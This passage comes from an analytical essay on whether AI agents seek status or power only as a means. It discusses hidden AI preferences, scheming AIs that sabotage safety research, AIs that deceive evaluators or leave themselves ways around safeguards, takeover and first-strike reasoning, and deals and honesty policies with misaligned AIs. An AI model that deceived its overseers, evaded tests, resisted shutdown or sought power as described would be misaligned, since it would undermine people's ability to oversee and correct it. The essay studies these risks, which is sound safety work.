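Suppose a society of retired engineers in another country offers each agent the title of Grand Master of Logistics. The title confers no powers, and nobody in either city has heard of the society. Both agents might accept if they had to give up nothing, since a title could conceivably be useful one day. The test is what each would give up for it. If the society wanted control of ten streets in return, the instrumental agent would refuse, while the vain one might agree if it cared about the society's opinion. The test would not work with a title that local shopkeepers respected, because the shopkeepers might then follow the timetable more willingly, and the instrumental agent would have a reason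 to give something up for it.

Next, each council offers control of the traffic lights on condition that a human official gets all the credit. The instrumental agent accepts readily. It may even prefer the arrangement, because people who don't know it runs the lights can't object to its control. The vain agent either bargains for a public announcement of its role or accepts, planning to reveal it later.

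The council could learn more by also offering powers unrelated to deliveries, such as control over the price of water. An agent with a limited task would turn these down, or at least give up nothing to get them. An agent that takes them in case they prove useful, even though it gets no credit for having them, is the kind that premise 4 predicts.

Last, each agent learns of a disused tunnel under its city where automatic carts could carry every parcel without the cooperation of any shopkeeper or councillor. The instrumental agent moves its deliveries underground and stops holding hearings and answering complaints. The vain agent has a reason to keep some lorries on the streets, where people can see how well it runs them.

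An agent might also refuse to use the tunnel because it thinks people should have a say in what happens under their city. The council could distinguish this agent from the vain one by permitting use of the carts but keeping them secret. The agent that cared about consent would then use them, while the vain one would still refuse because it would have no audience.

The clearest sign of a status drive is a willingness to give up results for recognition that changes nobody's conduct. An agent without that drive could still eagerly accept powers it doesn't need, even without credit, and that should worry people most.

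Alex Mallen describes a similar procedure for real AI systems in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026). Developers would offer an AI a choice between a guaranteed reward and, say, a 99 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. They would adjust the reward until the AI hardly cared which it got, then provide that reward during ordinary work unless they caught the AI undermining their control. Like the society's demand for ten streets, this procedure uses choices to measure what a reward is worth.

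Mallen tried a small version of this on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to answer a question about the Stamp Act and could choose between a $50 charity donation, with $5 more for a good answer, and a 90 per cent chance of getting any inexpensive thing it wanted, such as praise. In one of two runs it reluctantly chose the donation, and in the other it refused to choose. It denied having hidden preferences of this kind. Mallen is unsure how much to read into these replies, because the model's summarised reasoning suggests it thought such preferences would be unwelcome.

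The three offers have the same weakness. Mallen notes that an AI may hide what it wants because it expects developers would trust it with less if they knew. An agent that seeks trust as a means would have this reason whenever it suspected a test, so it would decline control of the traffic lights and the price of water. Developers would learn more from offers they had visibly honored many times, and from ordinary decisions the agent had no reason to think were tests.

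### Ambition without vanity

Without a status drive, an agent has no reason to resent a rival's prize or to take revenge for a snub that did it no practical harm. It would want a battle fleet only if the ships were useful to it, whereas some rising states have wanted one for prestige. So the optimists are right about conflicts in which the only thing to gain is a higher rank. These can be very destructive, because dividing money or territory doesn't settle them.

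An agent without a status drive still pursues access, allies and mandates, and this can look just as ambitious from outside. The delivery agent still has reasons to ask for the ring road, the lights and the goodwill of nine councillors. How far it goes depends on whether its task is open-ended, how many resources and how much risk the next step involves, and how much the next gain is worth compared with the last. Developers can influence all of these, so premise 4 is not true of all agents, though it may well be true of a capable agent with an open-ended task and easy ways to expand.

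An agent without a status drive can't be appeased with honours, which makes its ambition harder to contain in one respect. An established power can sometimes satisfy a rising one partly with recognition, such as a seat at a conference or a grander title, and governments have long given medals to people they didn't want to give authority. An agent that wants trust only for what it brings gains nothing from a medal with no practical benefit. Mallen similarly argues that it takes little to satisfy an AI that wants a high score for its own sake, but not one that wants the score because it leads to long-term power. People who wanted an agent without a status drive to stop expanding would have to give it something it could use, or make expansion harder.

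This is not a good reason to give AI agents a desire for medals. Mallen warns that satisfying an AI's easily met wishes may leave its more ambitious ones to drive its behaviour, much as a government that feeds people determined to overthrow it gives them more time to organise. Medals would help only if vanity were the agent's main fault. They also lose value as more agents receive them, since a title that every agent holds confers no rank.

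Payment could replace honours, and the sums might be tiny if developers can train the kind of caution that Forethought describes. If the caution is 10,000 times weaker, the payment rises from 10 cents to about $1,000 a day, which Forethought still considers affordable for a very capable agent. Developers would have to let the agent spend the money on its own goal, within limits they had checked for safety. The agent would also have to believe that the payments would continue, so Forethought suggests that developers make public commitments and build a long record of keeping them.

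## What happens to good conduct when a good name stops paying

Once the instrumental delivery agent had its tunnel, it no longer had a reason to deal with the shopkeepers or their complaints, though its goal was the same as before. A shopkeeper who had mistaken its patience for kindness would have discovered the mistake only then, because years of hearings had not revealed it.

*The Superintelligent Will* ends with a warning against relying on instrumental values to guarantee safe conduct in a system that might gain extreme power. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants only digits of pi, and people who arrange things so that it gets the most digits by promoting human welfare. If it later expects more digits from destroying humanity, its behaviour will "instantly take a sinister turn". An agent without a status drive values its standing instrumentally, so the warning applies to any good conduct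 that rests on that standing.

### Honour as a shortcut

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the point to promises in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another online supplement to their book. They imagine a young AI that is indifferent to human wishes but still weak enough for people to shut down. People offer to let it grow into a superintelligence if it promises to spend a significant fraction of the universe's resources on a future they would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against the deal because they expect that the AI would not value keeping promises for its own sake, and would have no practical reason to keep this one once nobody could punish it.

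People sometimes keep a promise even after the other party has done its part and has nothing more to offer. The usual explanation, which Yudkowsky and Soares accept, is that a reputation for keeping promises helped our ancestors make further deals. But the benefits of a good reputation come late, and an instinctive distaste for lying and cheating was easier to evolve than a tendency to be honest only when reputation is at stake. On this account, honour protects people's reputations without their having to work out each time whether anyone will find out.

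An AI could do the same work by calculation, like the agent that weighed a single theft against its future trade. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that gradient descent, which trains AI models through many small adjustments, would happen to find the shortcut that evolution found.

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that the shortcut can make partnerships possible that calculation would prevent. Suppose one partner puts up the money for a warehouse and the other manages it. If the manager runs it honestly, each earns 50. The manager could instead take 80 without any chance of being caught, leaving the investor with a loss of 20. A manager who only calculates would take the 80, so an investor who understands this stays out, and neither earns anything. Now suppose that cheating would make the manager feel as bad as losing 40 would. Cheating is then worth 40 to the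 manager and honesty 50, so the investor can safely join, and both end up better off.

The guilt helps the manager because it doesn't go away when there is a chance to cheat. It also has to be visible, since an investor who can't recognise an honest manager won't invest. Frank thought that people can often recognise this disposition, though imperfectly, partly because some signs of emotion are hard to fake.

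This weakens the optimists' reassurance. If AI has no pride because it never evolved as a social animal, the same reasoning suggests that it has no guilt or shame. Lacking social drives removes a restraint on ambition as well as a source of it. Designers might be able to give AI guilt and shame without pride, but natural selection won't have done so already.

Honour often fails to restrain humans, too. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that European colonisers broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. In eighteenth-century India, the East India Company backed the military commander Mir Jafar's bid to become ruler of Bengal, and soon effectively ruled Bengal itself. Some colonisers mostly kept their agreements, and many rulers have generously rewarded foreign supporters. So honour sometimes survives a large shift in power, but a weaker party can't count on it.

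### Telling who will keep a promise

An AI that would keep its promise may have no way to prove it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI company whose reckless rival is two months from building a superintelligence that would kill everyone and destroy the company's own AI. Both the company and its AI would gain from an honest deal, and the AI might truly commit itself. But the company couldn't tell this AI from one that was lying, or from one that was sincere but wrong about what it would do later.

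Yudkowsky and Soares compare the company to someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. The buyer should pay only if the car has more than an 80 per cent chance of working, so a moderate number of dishonest sellers can ruin the market for honest ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think the most likely kind of AI resembles a seller who is honest with mechanics and sells broken cars to everyone else. Such an AI would keep promises to anyone who could tell whether it meant to keep them, but people can't yet tell.

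The AI could offer tools for reading its mind, but people would have to trust the tools. An AI that is not very intelligent may be mistaken about how it will choose later, and a very intelligent one can probably deceive the people using the tools. The AI could also help build safeguards, but if it can design strong ones, it could leave itself a way around them.

Most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four, and Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that a superintelligence would view its earlier self's promises the same way. They offer the comparison cautiously, since it could easily make AI seem more human than it is. Still, honesty alone can't solve the problem, because a weak system can sincerely make a promise that its stronger successor will decide whether to keep.

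### Promises that would survive a change of power

The agent that Bostrom describes, which adopts promise-keeping as a final goal and lets others verify it, would have an artificial version of the manager's guilt. It adopts the goal to get better deals, but then keeps its promises even when doing so no longer serves its other goals. Bostrom claims that agents tend to protect their final goals, so an agent that values keeping its word has a reason not to let anyone, including itself, remove that value. The weak point is verification, because if others can't inspect the agent's goals, it can get the same deals by pretending to have adopted the new one and remain free to break them.

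Computer programs that can read each other's code avoid this problem. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the prisoners' dilemma, two prisoners each decide whether to inform on the other. If both stay silent, each serves two years, and if both inform, three. If only one informs, the informer serves one year and the other serves four. Informing shortens a prisoner's sentence whatever the other does, so two calculating prisoners who meet only once both inform and serve three years instead of two.

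In 2014 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, analysed a program called FairBot that plays this game after reading its opponent's code. FairBot cooperates, which here means staying silent, if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Against a program that always informs, it finds no such proof and informs too. The researchers proved that two FairBots cooperate instead of getting stuck, each waiting for proof about the other, even if they are written in different programming languages. They can do this without a sense of honour, a reputation or a second meeting.

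A variant called PrudentBot cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with it, but exploits certain "suckers". Yudkowsky and Soares worry that people would look like suckers to a superintelligence. If people would have released almost any AI that made the right promises, then making them was enough to get the superintelligence released, and it gains nothing by keeping them. Its promises would matter only if people could tell which AIs would break them and refused to release those.

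AI systems might also have trouble reading one another. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* (Leskelä, 2020) examines how several powerful AIs, none of them dominant, could make believable commitments to one another, and describes an obstacle to each method.

| Method | How it would work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Open code | Each agent reads how the other makes decisions | Modern systems are too tangled to read easily, and an agent can arrange something outside its code beforehand |
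| Shared arbiter | Agents jointly build a far more capable system that judges whether they are sincere | It may need more computing power than the deals are worth |
| Chain of trust | Two agents deal through a third that both trust | Some agents must already trust each other |
| Automatic device | A simple machine carries out the promise or threat | It can't handle complicated agreements, and it may misfire |
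| Delegate | An agent sends a representative with different incentives | Others must first believe in those incentives |
| Repetition | Agents that expect to meet again protect their records | As the stakes rise, they may expect fewer meetings |

Nobody knows how much more capable the arbiter would have to be. Leskelä notes that people still can't explain most of the behaviour of a roundworm with 302 neurons, despite years of work and far larger brains. A commenter on the essay doubted that the comparison is fair, because researchers have mapped the worm's connections but not their strengths, whereas anyone who inspects an AI model can have every number in it.

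Another commenter proposed a method that doesn't require understanding the code. Two agents could exchange copies, put each copy in made-up situations where it could get away with betrayal, and see what it does. Developers can already test their own models this way, though the tests reveal less if the model suspects the situation is made up. Another suggestion was that an agent could publicly commit to letting a particular neural network make a decision. This might help when a weak system makes promises on behalf of a stronger successor, because the old network would still decide whether to honour them, but the successor could mislead the old network about the facts.

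Leskelä also observes that promises may be easier to make believable than threats, because most of these methods need the other side's help. Someone who hopes to benefit from a promise will help verify it, while the target of a threat would rather not know how serious it is.

### Whether anyone is still watching

A powerful AI might behave well towards people because other AIs are watching. This would restrain it only if the others thought that its conduct towards people predicted its conduct towards them. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, a salesman can cheat any number of ordinary buyers and still have a good name among mechanics. European powers broke treaties with Native Americans, and the damage to their other dealings was evidently not enough to stop them. The other AIs might take more notice if any of them could one day become the weaker party, because an AI that betrays people as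 soon as they are weak might treat a declining AI the same way.

Bostrom raises the possibility that an AI has observers it can't see, since a superintelligence might not know whether others like it exist or whether it lives in a simulation run by another one. Suppose it would gain 100 by breaking a promise to people and lose 10,000 if a hidden observer punished it. A chance of just over 1 per cent that such an observer exists would be enough to deter it. But the AI also has to guess what the observer wants, and an observer might instead punish it for wasting resources on people. If the AI considers both punishments equally likely and equally severe, they cancel out. Bostrom says only that such possibilities complicate the AI's reasons in ways that nobody yet fully understands.

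Uncertainty about winning is a more ordinary restraint. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes a conflict in which people and AIs are equally likely to win and fighting would destroy 20 per cent of all resources. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more.

By the same calculation, an AI with a 90 per cent chance of winning can expect 72 per cent from fighting, and people can expect 8 per cent. Peace is still better for both as long as people keep between 8 and 28 per cent. If the AI has a 99 per cent chance of winning and the conflict would destroy only 1 per cent, that range shrinks to between about 1 and 2 per cent. Doubt about victory therefore leaves room for a settlement, but the terms get worse for people as the AI gets stronger.

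The settlement also has to last. If people expect the AI to be far stronger next year, they expect it to demand new terms then, so they have a reason to strike first. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to strike before they do, even if neither side cares about glory. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the fears that may have led to the Peloponnesian War and the First World War.

### Trade as a reason not to attack

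Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose giving advanced AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. Their argument starts from a model in which people and AIs can either attack or ignore each other. If both ignore each other, each gets 3,000. If one attacks while the other ignores it, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack.

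A treaty would not help, because nobody could enforce it against an AI that had disempowered humanity. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one that exchanges a vaccine design for computing time. In the model, each trade earns each side 3, and the two sides can keep trading indefinitely as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have taken by force.

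The model leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would in general only raise the number of trades needed. That isn't true if the discount rate and the gain per trade stay constant. If an AI valued each trade at 99.9 per cent of the one before, endless trade would be worth only 3,000 to it, so it would attack however long the trading could go on. Peace would require a discount factor above 0.9994. But if the gain from each trade, before discounting, were 0.05 per cent larger than the last, endless trade would be worth about 6,000 to the same AI, which would be enough for peace.

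Each side also has to expect the other to keep the peace. Suppose the AI has to choose once between attacking and trading, and trade is worth 6,000 if people are peaceful and nothing if they attack. It should trade only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below one half. If peaceful trade is worth 10,000, it should trade as long as it thinks that chance is below about 83 per cent. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AIs rights would help by signalling that people also intend to trade.

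Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI would have to be extremely powerful before trade with people lost its value. It could be better than people at every task and still gain from trading with them. Suppose that in an hour it can either design 1,000 proteins or repair 10 servers. In the time it takes to repair one server, it could design 100 proteins, so it gains by paying a person anything worth less than 100 designs to do the repair, even if the person takes an hour. But the person also needs food and power. If the AI could use the energy the person needs for that hour to make 150 more designs, it would do better by taking the energy. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this danger, but they expect a stronger AI to be less short of energy, because it might build fusion reactors.

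They also cite research on people. About twice as many studies find that trade goes with peace as find the opposite, and Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. This supports the general idea, but it is weaker evidence about an AI that far outmatches its trading partners, because the people involved needed each other, were roughly equal in ability and had whatever sense of honour humans share.

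Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI with no real constraints would have no reason to cooperate, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares say about superintelligence. The two pairs disagree mostly about how long it will take for an AI to reach that point and what people can do in the meantime. Rights could shorten this period, because an AI that earns money can spend it on becoming stronger. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as bans on buying weapons and on self-improvement without human oversight. They would base penalties on how much a violation helps the AI escape control, since the violation may not yet have harmed anyone. These duties could keep an AI dependent on trade for longer, but enforcement would have to stop the AI before it became able to ignore penalties.

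### Deals while the AI is still weak

Another approach is to make deals with AIs that don't expect to become powerful. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris consider an AI that secretly works against its developers but has less than a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. A better model will soon replace it and will probably have different goals, so the weaker AI, like people, has reason to fear a takeover by its successor.

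The developers would offer to pay such an AI for revealing its misalignment, reporting security holes or ending its sabotage of safety research. Since an AI can't own property, the payment would go to a foundation with trustees who represent the AI's interests. The foundation would hold most of it until later investigators, with better tools, could judge whether the AI had kept the deal. The AI would then have a stake in a future in which people remained in control. The proposal addresses a smaller problem than the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe. In a 2025 *Linkpost* announcing it, Shlegeris wrote that AIs able to take over probably wouldn't accept such a deal.

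The AI also has to believe the developers. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025), Lukas Finnveden points out that people control what an AI remembers and perceives, and routinely test it in invented situations. An AI that receives an offer of money for admitting to bad goals could reasonably suspect another test. Finnveden makes three proposals:

- Companies would never deceive an AI about the kinds of deals they might one day want to make honestly.
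- They would choose a fixed string of text and never lie to an AI where it appears, and would block everyone else from using it.
- They would compensate an AI later if it had harmed its own interests by helping them, especially if they had deceived it.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* turns these ideas into rules a company could adopt. The company would log every use of the special text, publish a compliance report each quarter and keep the weights of its deployed models so that it could compensate them later. It would also promise not to remove evidence of its violations from the training data of new models. A company that followed these rules would build a record that later AIs could learn about, and breaking one promise would make its next offer less believable.

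Developers, however, face the same temptation as the AI. The payment comes due after the dangerous period, when they may no longer need the AI's help. Their reputation then restrains them only if they still want to deal with other AIs. Otherwise the AI has to rely on human honour, the law and the trustees. Stastny and colleagues say the fundamental bottleneck is the difficulty of making human promises believable. Yudkowsky and Soares oppose trusting an AI's promises about its conduct as a superintelligence, but still insist that people should keep their own promises. They object to a trick from 2024, in which users sometimes got more thorough answers from ChatGPT by promising it $2,000 they had no intention of paying.

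*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that the two sides' doubts about each other roughly multiply. Suppose an AI would help for a payment worth at least 10, and the help is worth 30 to the developer. With complete trust, any price between 10 and 30 suits both. If each thinks there is only an even chance that the other will deliver, the AI wants at least 20 and the developer will pay at most 15, so there is no deal.

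The essay favors deals that need little trust. In a single conversation, an AI can prove that it has been misbehaving, and the developer can check the evidence and pay at once with something it can't take back. Good research is harder to check, and a promise not to take over is the hardest, so the essay considers that promise worth relatively little. An AI could also agree sincerely and then change its values during a long deployment. Deals may therefore help most by buying information that people can use to protect themselves, because that information stays useful even if the AI later turns against them.

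### When a means becomes an end

People often come to value for its own sake something they first pursued for other reasons. Bostrom's example is someone who expects to love a future child for its own sake but doesn't yet care much about children. Training might have a similar effect on AI. If developers reward a model for answers that people approve of, the model might learn to value approval itself, or the honesty that often earns it. Either value could outlast the agent's need for people, but the two would have very different effects.

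An agent that valued honesty for its own sake would have something like the manager's guilt. If it valued approval for its own sake instead, it would still have a use for people after it stopped depending on them, but only as a source of approval. It might deceive them or take control of whatever records their approval. If it wanted more approval than its rivals, it would have the status drive that the optimists expected it to lack.

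*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* discusses a related possibility, an AI that wants a high score in training for its own sake. Mallen thinks developers could easily satisfy such an AI, but others could also offer it rewards. Whether it behaved well might then depend largely on who it expected to control its rewards in the future.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that training an AI to love keeping promises will not instil the value its developers intend. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar and fat because those foods helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and people now satisfy it with ice cream. A superintelligence trained to keep promises might, for example, end up making and keeping millions of trivial promises to itself. They also think that today's models may keep their word because training has taught them to talk like honourable people, and that this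 habit would fail as the systems became far more intelligent. They support this prediction mostly with an analogy to evolution, but unlike evolution, developers can test a model and correct it during training.

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 address the question only indirectly. In El and Zou's experiment, training models to win approval made them less honest. Yang and colleagues' AI merchants went back to inventing product features when their ratings recovered, unless they kept a stored reminder, which suggests that honesty was still a means for them. Because the merchants were not retrained, the result is weak evidence about what longer training could do.

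More encouragingly, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut in the office tasks of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues. They may have come to value following the rules, but they may also have suspected a test or learned a habit. According to *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, current models are so sensitive to their prompts that a value that seems firm in one setting may disappear in another.

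A better experiment would train one group of models with human approval and another without it, then put both in situations where neither approval nor honesty could gain them anything. If only the first group gave up part of its task to win approval or keep its word, training would have turned a means into something like an end. Even then, people could still switch these models off, and a model that knows this may behave well for that reason alone. Nobody can safely test this by giving a model the power to prevent its own shutdown.
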